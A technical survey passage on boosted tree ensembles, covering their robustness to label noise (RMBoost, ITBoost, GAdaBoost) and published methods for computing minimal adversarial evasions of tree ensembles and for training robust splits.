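| Method | Mean rank, clean labels | Uniform 10% | Adversarial 10% | Uniform 20% | Adversarial 20% |
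|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 2.38 | 3.88 | 8.11 | 8.78 | 16.37 |
| RMBoost | 3.31 | 1.71 | 3.88 | 4.10 | 10.82 |
| LogitBoost | 3.63 | 3.27 | 6.92 | 7.54 | 16.68 |
| GentleBoost | 4.69 | 3.38 | 7.19 | 7.88 | 16.16 |
| BrownBoost | 5.50 | 2.72 | 5.48 | 6.36 | 13.90 |
| RobustBoost | 5.94 | 3.08 | 7.30 | 7.37 | 15.22 |
| XGBoost, quadratic | 6.00 | 1.65 | 3.53 | 2.83 | 9.42 |
| Robust-GBDT | 6.63 | 2.82 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 13.26 |
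| LPBoost | 6.94 | 4.39 | 8.01 | 8.97 | 18.12 |

XGBoost with the quadratic loss loses the least accuracy in all four noise settings. This is probably partly because, for a weighted sum, uniform noise multiplies the solution of the quadratic problem by 1 - 2η without changing its direction. But even on clean labels, quadratic XGBoost has an error of 22% on the credit data and 34% on the diabetes data, against 14% and 26% for RMBoost. At 10% uniform noise, the mean error over the eight data sets is about 20% for RMBoost, 22% for AdaBoost and 23% for quadratic XGBoost.

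RMBoost's advantage over AdaBoost is smaller on three larger problems, for which Mazuelas and Álvarez drew 5,000 training examples each. At 10% uniform noise, RMBoost is one point better on the first, level on the second and one point worse on the third. At 20% it leads by one or two points. They tested XGBoost only with the quadratic loss, so the experiments do not show how RMBoost compares with gradient-boosted trees as people normally use them.

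The minimax risk estimates the error on clean labels to within about four points. At 10% noise it overestimates the error on all eight data sets by one to six points, as one would expect when wrong labels lower every base classifier's measured agreement.

### Why wrong labels keep large gradients

With the logistic loss, the size of an example's gradient is the probability the ensemble assigns to the opposite label. As the ensemble learns the true pattern, this probability falls towards 0 for correctly labelled examples and rises towards 1 for mislabelled ones.

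If a leaf has 100 truly positive examples, ten of them mislabelled, and no tree can separate those ten from the rest, the score settles at ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model gives the positive class a probability of 90%. At that score, each of the 90 correct labels has a gradient of size 0.1 and each of the ten wrong ones has a gradient of size 0.9 in the opposite direction, so the two groups' gradients cancel. The model still predicts the correct class for all 100 examples.

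Mislabelled examples cause problems when a split can separate them from correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled tenth of the examples in the leaf accounts for 90% of the squared gradients. With λ = 1 in XGBoost's formula, splitting off a single mislabelled example has a gain of 0.41 before subtracting the penalty γ for an extra leaf, 81 times the gain from splitting off a correctly labelled one. A penalty above 0.41 would block this split, but it would also block splits of equal gain that isolate rare, correctly labelled cases.

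### ITBoost and the history of errors

Since hard examples have large gradients too, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, propose to judge an example by its history. The residual is the negative gradient, written g here. For every example, ITBoost writes down a 1 in each round with a positive residual and a 0 otherwise. It then computes the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if the string compresses well, and rescales the complexities in each round to run from 0 to 1. The next tree fits the residuals by least squares with the weight

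|g| × exp(-complexity).

The idea is that clean but difficult examples have a regular history, either a constant sign or a steady alternation, whereas mislabelled ones cause erratic flips. The analysis assumes that the noise is random and symmetric, with a rate below ½, and that mislabelled examples are more complex on average than clean ones.

The second assumption is doubtful. With the logistic loss, which Su and colleagues use in their analysis, a residual always has the sign of its label, so every sign history is constant and its complexity cannot distinguish between examples. The method needs a loss like the squared loss, where the residual y - F(x) changes sign when the score overshoots the label. But with such a loss, a mislabelled example whose score follows its neighbours' labels instead of its own has a large residual of constant sign, and irregular signs tend to come from examples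 the ensemble has already fitted closely.

The weight also penalizes suspect examples less than it appears to. The complexity factor never falls below exp(-1), or 0.37, while the factor |g| gives more weight to large errors. In the leaf with ten wrong labels, ordinary boosting with the squared loss settles at a score of 0.80. Weighting by |g| alone would lower the score to 0.50, and applying the maximum penalty to all ten wrong labels would raise it only to 0.66, so they would still have more influence than in ordinary boosting.

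Su and colleagues also present a theorem that the risk falls faster when the complexity gap is wide, but the proof uses an upper bound on the difference in weighting as a lower bound. As a counterexample, suppose every clean example has complexity 0.5, while 49% of the mislabelled ones have complexity 0 and 51% have complexity 1. The mislabelled examples are more complex on average, yet their mean weighting factor is 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the clean ones.

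Su and colleagues explicitly exclude systematic and adversarial noise. If a bank's staff always label one type of fraud as honest, the residuals for those transactions will look like those of hard but correctly labeled cases, and ITBoost will give them full weight. Su and colleagues argue that no method can tell the two apart without clean validation data or other outside help. RMBoost's theorem does cover such errors, but only with the 2η term.

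On five public data sets without added noise, ITBoost had a reported mean accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 88.6% for TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained for tables, and 86.7% for CatBoost, the best of the other boosters. On Bioresponse, a data set with 1,776 features, ITBoost scored 92% and its seven competitors scored between 76% and 81%. Changing example weights would not normally produce gains this large on unaltered data. Label noise already in the data is not an obvious explanation, because the test folds would contain it too. The results need independent replication.

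The noise tests used one data set, Jasmine, on which ITBoost outperformed all the competitors. Su and colleagues describe its performance as consistently high even at extreme noise levels, and they tested symmetric noise up to 50%. Under their definition, that rate makes two-class labels random, so high accuracy would be impossible unless the experiment defined the rate differently. Su and colleagues left out boosters designed for noise, citing a lack of maintained open-source implementations, although Mazuelas and Álvarez ran several. Training ITBoost on Jasmine took 14 seconds, against 0.2 for LightGBM, and the extra computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.

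### Filtering before boosting

*GAdaBoost* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes suspect labels before boosting begins. The algorithm divides the training examples into compact groups, called granular balls, and splits each group until all its labels match. If a mixed group cannot be split further, the algorithm deletes the minority labels. It also discards any group with a single member. Boosting then starts from a subset of the remaining examples and adds more from the groups where the last base classifier made a mistake.

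With 5% to 30% of the labels wrong, GAdaBoost beat SAMME, the usual multi-class version of AdaBoost, on seven to ten of 12 data sets, depending on the noise rate. None of the differences is significant at the 5% level; the smallest p-value is 0.052. The test labels were probably noisy too. On the shuttle data, for example, GAdaBoost's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% as the noise rises from 5% to 30%, which is what a perfect classifier would score on noisy test labels. The gain in speed is clearer, with GAdaBoost several times to dozens of times faster than SAMME.

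### XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost

The figures above for RMBoost, ITBoost and GAdaBoost come from the papers that introduced them. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) provides some independent evidence on the standard systems, comparing XGBoost and LightGBM with a plain gradient boosting machine. XGBoost started with similar accuracy to the plain version but tolerated noise far less well, only slightly better than a random forest. LightGBM behaved almost exactly like XGBoost. All three fit trees to gradients, so settings such as tree size may explain the gap as much as the algorithms do.

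*TabICLv2* (2026) presents a neural network pre-trained for tables and compares it with CatBoost and other tree-based methods on six two-class data sets, chosen because they seemed to contain little noise. The network's developers ran the test, replacing up to half of the training labels with random ones, which makes up to about a quarter of the labels wrong if the random ones are evenly split. The network's performance tended to fall less than that of the tree-based methods. CatBoost had tuned default settings, early stopping and an ensemble of models from eight-fold cross-validation, so poor configuration is unlikely to explain its larger drop.

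## The smallest change that fools a tree ensemble

Clean labels do not protect a tree ensemble from evasion. The margin doesn't show how far an input is from a wrong prediction, and an attacker has no slope to follow, because the score is constant inside each box and jumps at the edges. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, worked out how to compute the distance exactly. They start from the optimal evasion problem:

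minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x),

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, c is the classifier's prediction and d measures the size of the change. Their method handles the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ measures and assumes that the attacker knows the whole model.

Finding the smallest change that fools the ensemble for each test input gives the robust error at every budget. If the smallest changes for five correctly classified inputs are 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can fool three of the five.

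### Why the problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by translating a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has three alternatives, such as "A, or not B, or C". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

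In the translation, each letter becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three letters one after another, and only one path through the tree makes all three alternatives false. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value -13, and every other leaf has the value 1. For example, the tree for "A, or not B, or C" returns -13 when A is false, B is true and C is false.

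An input that makes all 13 clauses true has a score of 13. If even one clause is false, the score is at most 12 - 13 = -1. Finding an input with a positive score is therefore the same as solving the puzzle, so finding any evasion is NP-complete, and finding the smallest is at least as hard.

An attacker usually has an input of the other class to start from, but this does not make the smallest change easy to find. Suppose the 13 trees give a negative score when every feature is zero, and we add another feature, also zero, with a stump that raises the score by 170 once this feature reaches 100. The 13 trees total at least -169, so raising the new feature to 100 always makes the score positive. But an L∞ change of 1 is enough only if the puzzle has a solution.

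The proof concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles people train in practice may be much easier to evade. The proof also requires trees with several levels. Andriushchenko and Hein later showed that the smallest L∞ change is easy to compute for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split.

### The program for a single tree

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the evasion problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. They illustrate the method with one tree, two features and the input x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3. The tree has three tests and four leaves:

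- If x₀ < 2, the next test is x₀ < 1. The leaf value is -2 for "yes" and 1 for "no".
- If x₀ ≥ 2, the next test is x₁ < 1. The leaf value is 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no".

The input reaches the first leaf and scores -2. An evasion has to bring the score to zero or above.

The program describes the altered input by the results of the three tests. The predicate variables p₀, p₁ and p₂ stand for x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1, and each is 1 if the test is true and 0 otherwise. The leaf variables l₁ to l₄ are 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the others. Six constraints connect them:

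1. p₁ ≤ p₀, because a number below 1 is also below 2.
2. l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, because the input reaches exactly one leaf.
3. l₁ + l₂ = p₀, because the input reaches one of the first two leaves exactly when the first test is true.
4. l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 - l₂, so the first leaf requires x₀ < 1 and the second rules it out.
5. l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 - l₄, which does the same for the other two leaves.
6. -2l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0, the mislabel constraint, which requires the score to change sign.

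(Kantchelian and colleagues give the third leaf as 1 in the caption of their drawing but as -1 in the mislabel constraint. The smallest change is the same in both cases.)

The L0 objective counts the altered features. Here it is 1 - p₁ + p₂, which is zero for the original input, where p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. Raising x₀ to 1 or more sets p₁ to 0 and adds 1 to the objective. Lowering x₁ below 1 sets p₂ to 1 and also adds 1.

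The constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ leaves six combinations of the predicate variables, few enough to check by hand.

| p₀, p₁, p₂ | Region | Score | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | x₀ < 1, x₁ ≥ 1 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | x₀ < 1, x₁ < 1 | -2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ < 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 0, 0, 0 | x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ < 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |

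The first two rows violate the mislabel constraint. Of the other four, two change only one feature, raising x₀ to 1 or 2, so the minimum L0 distance is 1. Under L2, the only optimum is (1, 3), at a distance of 1.

Without the first constraint, the program could set p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1, which would mean that x₀ is both at least 2 and below 1. This impossible input would reach the fourth leaf at an L0 distance of zero.

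A solver can avoid checking every combination by first letting the predicate variables take fractional values. The fractional solution with the smallest L0 distance here has p₀ = p₁ = 5/7 and p₂ = 0, with a distance of 2/7. No solution with every variable set to 0 or 1 can have a smaller distance, and L0 distances for such solutions are whole numbers, so a change with distance 1 must be optimal. On larger problems, the solver fixes predicate variables to 0 or 1 one by one and recomputes this lower bound each time. It discards every branch whose bound is at least the distance of the best change found so far.

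### Why only the thresholds matter

A feature can take infinitely many values, but the program has to consider only a few. The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and all the values in an interval give the same result in every test. If the original value is already in the interval the attacker wants, the attacker leaves the feature alone. Otherwise, the smallest change is to move the feature to the nearest end of that interval. In the example, every x₀ from 1 up to 2 leads to the same leaf, so an attacker aiming for that leaf has no reason to move x₀ past 1.

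A feature with K thresholds therefore has only K + 1 possible costs. For x₀ under the squared L2 distance, these are 0, 1 and 4, and the expression 4 - 3p₀ - p₁ gives the right one for each interval. The cost for x₁ is 4p₂. Adding the two gives the full objective,

4 - 3p₀ - p₁ + 4p₂.

The L1 distance works the same way. For L∞, the program minimises an extra variable b that must be at least as large as the change to each feature, so the constraints are 2 - p₀ - p₁ ≤ b and 2p₂ ≤ b.

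To make x₁ < 1 true, the attacker must lower x₁ to just below 1, so the distance can be arbitrarily close to 2 but must exceed it. Kantchelian and colleagues move such features 0.0001 past the threshold.

### From one tree to a thousand

Each tree adds its own leaf variables and constraints, but trees that use the same test share its predicate variable. Only the mislabel constraint combines the leaf values of all the trees. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with four levels of tests has up to 15,000 predicate variables and 16,000 leaf variables. The leaf variables don't have to be restricted to whole numbers, because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once the predicate variables are whole numbers.

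The program grows only in proportion to the ensemble, but the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. If each of 784 pixels had a single threshold, there would be about 10²³⁶ combinations.

The program can also include rules about which inputs are possible. Suppose K yes-or-no features record a file's type, and each file has exactly one type. If pᵢ is 1 when xᵢ < 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the constraint p₁ + … + p_K = K - 1 keeps the attacker from giving a file more than one type or none. The L0 objective can give more weight to features that are harder to change.

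Kantchelian and colleagues offer a greedy method for L0 when the exact program is too slow. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest in the attacker's direction, and stops when the prediction flips. Because it tests one feature at a time, it can miss two changes that only help together.

The greedy method finds the best single change by going through each tree once, following every branch that an input with at most one altered feature could take. At each leaf it records which feature has to change, the interval its value has to move to and the effect on the tree's score. Adding up these effects over all the trees gives the best feature and interval. With 1,000 trees of 15 tests each, this takes at most 15,000 tests. Brute force would run the whole ensemble again for every threshold, which is up to 15 million tree evaluations.

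### Telling a 2 from a 6

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the exact method on MNIST, using only the handwritten digits 2 and 6. This gave them 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Their boosted ensemble, trained with XGBoost, had 1,000 trees with four levels of splits and misclassified five test images (0.25%). A random forest of 80 much deeper trees misclassified four.

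They compared these with five other classifiers: two linear ones, a neural network with three hidden layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a classifier that takes the maximum of several linear functions for each digit. For 100 test images that all the models classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would flip each model's prediction. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool in all four norms. The support vector machine seemed the hardest.

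Part of the comparison is biased against the trees. The solver found the exact smallest change for the trees, the linear classifiers and the maximum of linear functions, but it could not handle the neural network or the support vector machine. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two with approximate searches, which may have missed smaller changes, so both models could be less robust than they appear. The comparison with the linear classifiers is exact on both sides, however, and the trees were easier to fool even though the linear classifiers made six times as many test errors.

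Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, later applied the exact program to another XGBoost ensemble for the same two digits, also with 1,000 trees of depth four. The smallest L∞ change that fooled it averaged 0.065, or about 17 of the 255 grey levels. The smallest L1 change averaged 0.57, so the changes to all the pixels added up to little more than turning one black pixel mid-grey.

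Reviewers of Kantchelian and colleagues' ICML paper objected that a single image data set provided little evidence about other applications. One reviewer suspected that boosting had selected only a few pixels, which would make the ensemble easy to fool because each pixel would carry a lot of weight. This explanation fits one of the paper's own results, that the linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the weights on a few pixels, was considerably easier to fool than the one with an L2 penalty.

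The later results show the same weakness on data other than digits. Zhang and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and found that the smallest L∞ change that fools the ensemble averaged below 0.07 on eight of nine data sets. The exception was a small breast cancer data set, where the average was 0.22 and the ensemble had only four trees.

Random forests handled wrong labels better than AdaBoost in several of the earlier experiments, but they offer only modest protection against altered inputs. In the appendix of *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, fooling a random forest took a larger L∞ change than fooling the boosted trees on seven of the nine data sets, but at most about two and a half times as large. On the full set of ten digits, the forest was easier to fool, with an average change of 0.009 against 0.014 for the boosted trees. The averages cover different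 numbers of test inputs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues also used their greedy method to train an ensemble that is harder to fool. In each round of adversarial boosting, they

1. take each of the 11,876 training images and change up to 28 pixels to make the current ensemble's margin on it as small as possible,
2. add these altered copies to the original images, with the correct labels,
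3. fit the next tree to the enlarged set, then throw the copies away.

The budget of 28 pixels is the length of the image's diagonal, which was considered too few to make a 2 look like a 6. Across 1,000 rounds, the booster trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at a time. Each round needs new altered images because the previous tree has changed the ensemble and therefore which pixels are most worth attacking.

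The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error. The finished ensemble misclassified four test images, one fewer than the ordinary boosted ensemble. Under L0, it was harder to fool than any other model, including the support vector machine, but under L1, L2 and L∞ it was significantly easier to fool than the ordinary ensemble.

The attacker's budget probably explains this. An L0 attacker can change a pixel by any amount, so training on images altered this way makes the ensemble less dependent on a few pixels but does not push its thresholds away from the images' pixel values. For example, fooling one ensemble might require moving a single pixel by 0.5, while fooling another might require moving 50 pixels by 0.005 each.

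| Smallest change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 pixels by 0.005 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

The second ensemble is 50 times as robust under L0 but 100 times less robust under L∞. A reviewer asked whether training against several norms at once would avoid the problem, but Kantchelian and colleagues did not test this.

The gain under L0 is also less certain than the other results. The solver could not finish on the hardened ensemble even after a day on a six-core computer, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it the greedy method's answer as a starting point and reported the best change it found within an hour. A difficult search doesn't mean the ensemble is hard to fool, and the reported change is only an upper limit on the smallest one, so the true L0 robustness may be lower.

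*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) still retrains XGBoost security detectors on altered copies, but makes the copies once instead of in every round. Other methods account for the attacker when choosing each split, so they need no altered copies.

### Attacking with nothing but predictions

The exact program requires full knowledge of the trees. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can find small changes by submitting inputs and observing only the predicted class.

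Small changes to the input usually leave the predicted class the same, so the attacker can't tell whether they are making progress. Cheng and colleagues search over directions in which to move the input. For each direction, they measure how far the input has to move before the prediction flips. This distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, even if the classifier's output changes abruptly.

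The one-tree example illustrates this. From (0, 3), the prediction flips when x₀ reaches 1. An attacker who moves straight along x₀ reaches that threshold after a distance of 1. At 30 degrees to that direction, the distance is 1.15, and at 60 degrees it is 2. The distance therefore shrinks steadily as the angle decreases from 60 degrees to zero, whereas the score stays at -2 until x₀ reaches the threshold.

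The attack has four steps:

1. Start in the direction of a known input from another class.
2. Find the distance to the boundary in this direction by trying points further and further away until the prediction flips, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip.
3. Turn the direction slightly in 20 random ways and measure the distance for each.
4. Use the differences to estimate which way to turn, move the direction that way and repeat from step 3.

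Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on two LightGBM ensembles, one for MNIST with 98% accuracy and one for HIGGS, a data set of particle collisions. The table shows the average L2 change after different numbers of queries.

| HIGGS: queries | L2 change | MNIST: queries | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.35 | 5,125 | 0.61 |
| 11,139 | 0.22 | 11,858 | 0.56 |
| 29,598 | 0.17 | 32,230 | 0.55 |

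On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries hardly reduced the change. The attack may have nearly reached the smallest possible change, or the search may have stalled far from it.

Most of the queries go into measuring distances to the boundary. *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs fewer because it checks only whether a slight change of direction makes the distance shorter or longer, which takes one query. The attacker tests the point at the old distance in the new direction. If the prediction has already flipped there, the boundary is closer in that direction.

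### Moving from leaf to leaf

Attacks based only on predictions do not use the trees' structure. Like Kantchelian and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the trees, but they replace the exact optimization program with a much faster search.

Their method describes an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one in each tree. Every leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, and the ensemble's score is constant where all the boxes on the list overlap. The point of this overlap that is closest to the original input is easy to find, since each feature either keeps its value or moves to the nearest edge. The search starts from a misclassified input, then repeats these steps:

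1. List every way to replace a single leaf with another leaf from the same tree such that the boxes still overlap.
2. Discard the lists that give the correct prediction.
3. Switch to the list whose overlap is closest to the original input, and stop if none is closer than the current one.

In the one-tree example, suppose the search starts at (5, 3), in the leaf with value 2. The closest point in that leaf's box to the original input (0, 3) is (2, 3), at a distance of 2. Switching to the leaf for 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 reduces the distance to 1. The only closer leaf contains the original input and predicts correctly, so the search stops at the optimum.

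Each step is fast because switching one leaf changes the score by the difference between two leaf values, so the search doesn't need to run the other trees again. It can also skip any tree whose box does not touch the current closest point, since changing that tree's leaf could not bring the point closer. On the ten-digit ensemble, a step considered about 370 switches on average, which Zhang and colleagues estimate takes about as long as one full prediction. Sign-OPT, by comparison, uses 200 predictions per step.

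Several features may have to change together to reach a new leaf, so a simpler search that moves one feature at a time can get stuck. On MNIST, it got stuck at an average L2 change of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for switching leaves. Zhang and colleagues reduced the 0.108 to 0.072 by adding small random changes whenever the search got stuck. They also start each search from 20 different inputs and keep the best result.

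The table compares four methods on ordinary boosted ensembles. The Cube method, by Andriushchenko and Hein, pushes a few randomly chosen features to the edge of an L∞ budget and keeps the change if it lowers the margin. Each entry gives the average L∞ change and, in brackets, the time per input.

| Data set | Exact program | Switching leaves | Cube | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 (0.01 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.530 (0.2 s) | 0.258 (0.3 s) |
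| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.065 (29 s) | 0.097 (0.2 s) | 0.143 (2.4 s) | 0.480 (2.7 s) |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.2 s) | 0.056 (4.4 s) | 0.195 (3.7 s) |
| Forest cover | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.036 (1.0 s) | 0.047 (0.5 s) |
| HIGGS | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.005 (0.9 s) | 0.009 (0.5 s) |

Switching leaves is about 87,000 times faster than the exact program on HIGGS and finds almost the same change. It does worst on image data. On the ten digits, the change it finds is about twice as large as necessary, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ratio is 2.15. For random forests, the result is never more than 17% above the optimum. (The exact averages for the slowest ensembles cover only 50 inputs instead of 500, so the ratios are approximate.)

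Sign-OPT's changes on the ten digits are 14 times as large as necessary. Anyone who relied on Sign-OPT to judge the ensemble would conclude that fooling it takes a shift of about 50 grey levels, when fewer than four are enough. Weak attacks can also make a defence look successful when it only makes small adversarial changes harder to find.

The exact program avoids this error, but it takes longer when an ensemble is harder to fool. Hongge Chen and colleagues trained ensembles to classify the ten digits and resist altered inputs. For these ensembles, the smallest L∞ change averaged 0.27, and finding it took about 20 minutes per image, compared with six for ensembles without that training. Searching by switching leaves took a quarter of a second and found changes within 7% of the smallest. This search gives only an upper limit on the smallest change, so ruling out a smaller one requires a certificate.

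## Choosing splits that survive perturbation

An attacker evades a tree ensemble by moving feature values past thresholds. Training can make this harder by placing thresholds where few inputs can cross them. Ordinary split scores ignore how far the training examples lie from a threshold.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points in a plane. Ordinary training would pick a horizontal split that classifies eight of them correctly, but all eight lie so close to the line that a small L∞ change can push any of them across. In the worst case, its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0. A vertical split classifies only seven points correctly, but no change of that size can push any of the seven across, so its accuracy stays at 0.7.

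### The worst-case score

Chen and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker change each one by up to ε. Each split tests a single feature, so only changes to that feature affect it. For a split on feature j at threshold t, the ambiguity set contains the training examples whose value of feature j lies between t - ε and t + ε. The attacker can send each of these examples to either side of the split but cannot move any others across it.

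Let S be any ordinary split score, such as XGBoost's gain. Robust training chooses the split with the highest worst-case score,

max over j and t of [ min over placements of S(left, right) ],

where a placement is one way of dividing the ambiguity set between the two sides. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

An ambiguity set of k examples can be placed in 2ᵏ ways, over a million for k = 20, and the booster would have to search them at every candidate threshold. Chen and colleagues avoid this search for single trees that separate two classes. For these trees, the usual scores depend only on how many examples of each class are on each side, so ten ambiguous examples of each class leave 11 × 11 = 121 combinations to consider. The attacker does the most damage by making the class proportions on the two sides as similar as possible, so Chen and colleagues look for that placement directly.

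After the first round of gradient boosting, the examples have different gradients, so counting them is not enough. Suppose the gradients at a node add up to zero. The attacker can reduce the gain to zero only by finding a group of ambiguous examples whose gradients exactly cancel those fixed on the left. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

### Four cases and six points

For XGBoost, Chen and colleagues therefore compute the gain for only four placements and use the lowest:

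1. No example moves.
2. The whole ambiguity set goes to the right.
3. The whole ambiguity set goes to the left.
4. The ambiguous examples on the left and right swap sides.

This takes constant time per threshold and changes only the part of XGBoost that scores splits.

Suppose a node has three negative examples, at 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45, and three positive ones, at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90. The threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.15, so the four middle examples are ambiguous. In the first round with the logistic loss, with λ = 1 and no charge for extra leaves, XGBoost's formula gives these gains:

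| Case | Left side | Right side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 negative | 3 positive | 1.286 |
| All right | 1 negative | 2 negative, 3 positive | 0.156 |
| All left | 3 negative, 2 positive | 1 positive | 0.156 |
| Swap | 1 negative, 2 positive | 2 negative, 1 positive | 0.143 |

The robust score is 0.143. Suppose a split on a second feature puts three negative examples and one positive one on the left and the other two positive ones on the right, with no example within 0.15 of the threshold, so its gain is 0.583 in all four cases. Ordinary XGBoost would choose the first feature and the robust version the second. At prediction time, an attacker could cause four errors among the six examples with the first split, but the second split would still make only one.

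The four cases can miss the worst placement. If the attacker moves one negative example to the right and both ambiguous positive examples to the left, each side has as many positives as negatives and the gain is zero. Each of the four cases is a possible attack, so the minimum gain across them can be higher than the true worst-case gain but never lower.

### Results from 2019

Chen and colleagues trained ordinary and robust XGBoost ensembles with the same number of trees on eleven data sets and measured the average L∞ change needed to fool them. For five two-class problems, they computed the smallest change with the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues. The other problems had more than two classes or took too long to solve exactly, so they used Cheng and colleagues' prediction-only attack, which gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. The table covers ten of the data sets,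 with the ordinary ensemble's figure first in each pair.

| Data set | Trees | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Average L∞ change | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.3 | 96.4%, 97.8% | 0.201, 0.406 | exact |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.2 | 77.3%, 78.6% | 0.047, 0.114 | exact |
| cod-rna | 80 | 0.2 | 96.5%, 88.0% | 0.034, 0.054 | exact |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.1 | 98.0%, 95.9% | 0.031, 0.037 | exact |
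| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 99.8%, 99.7% | 0.064, 0.315 | exact |
| MNIST, ten digits | 200 | 0.3 | 98.0%, 98.0% | 0.072, 0.373 | attack |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 0.1 | 90.3%, 90.3% | 0.049, 0.156 | attack |
| Forest cover | 80 | 0.2 | 87.7%, 84.7% | 0.061, 0.081 | attack |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.05 | 76.0%, 70.9% | 0.014, 0.022 | attack |
| webspam | 100 | 0.05 | 99.2%, 98.3% | 0.024, 0.049 | attack |

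Robust splitting worked best on images. On the ten digits, it increased the average change from 0.072 to 0.373 without reducing accuracy. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, which probably explains why thresholds with few examples nearby were easy to find. On cod-rna, a set of RNA sequences described by eight features, the average change rose by just 0.02, while the error rate more than tripled. Outside the image data, only the breast cancer ensemble had an average change larger than the ε used in training.

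The attack seems to understate the improvement. On all five problems where Chen and colleagues used both methods, the exact program showed a larger relative gain. For the digits 2 and 6, robust training made the ensemble 2.4 times as hard to fool according to the attack, but 4.9 times according to the exact program. The same is probably true for the ten digits, since Zhang and colleagues later found exact averages of 0.014 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.27 for robustly trained ones.

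Robust splitting also avoided the main failure of adversarial boosting, which had made the classifier for 2 and 6 easier to fool under L1, L2 and L∞. The robust ensemble was harder to fool than an ordinary one under all three, although training considered only L∞. Both had 1,000 trees, but the robust trees had six levels of splits and the ordinary trees had four. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting leaves a weakness in the first few trees, which it grows before training includes many altered copies. Robust splitting applies from the first tree. Ordinary ensembles remained much easier to fool at every depth they tried, so shallower trees were no substitute for robust splitting.

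### Attackers who change their plans

The max-min score lets the attacker move first. The booster computes the score as though it could set the leaf values after seeing which examples had moved, but a real attacker acts on a finished ensemble. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, reverse the order. For each candidate split, their algorithm looks for leaf values a and b that minimise

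Σ ℓ(a, y) over the left + Σ ℓ(b, y) over the right + Σ max(ℓ(a, y), ℓ(b, y)) over the ambiguity set,

where ℓ is the loss on one example with label y. Once a and b are fixed, the attacker's best move for one example does not depend on the others, so there is no need to search the 2ᵏ placements. If ℓ is convex, so is the whole sum, and standard numerical methods can minimise it.

TREANT also replaces the L∞ budget with rules. Each rule specifies which feature the attacker can change, for which starting values, by how much, and how much of a total budget the change uses. The attacker can apply rules until the budget runs out. In the wine quality experiment, for example, the attacker can use 20 units of the budget to raise the alcohol content by half a percentage point if it is below 11%, but cannot lower it.

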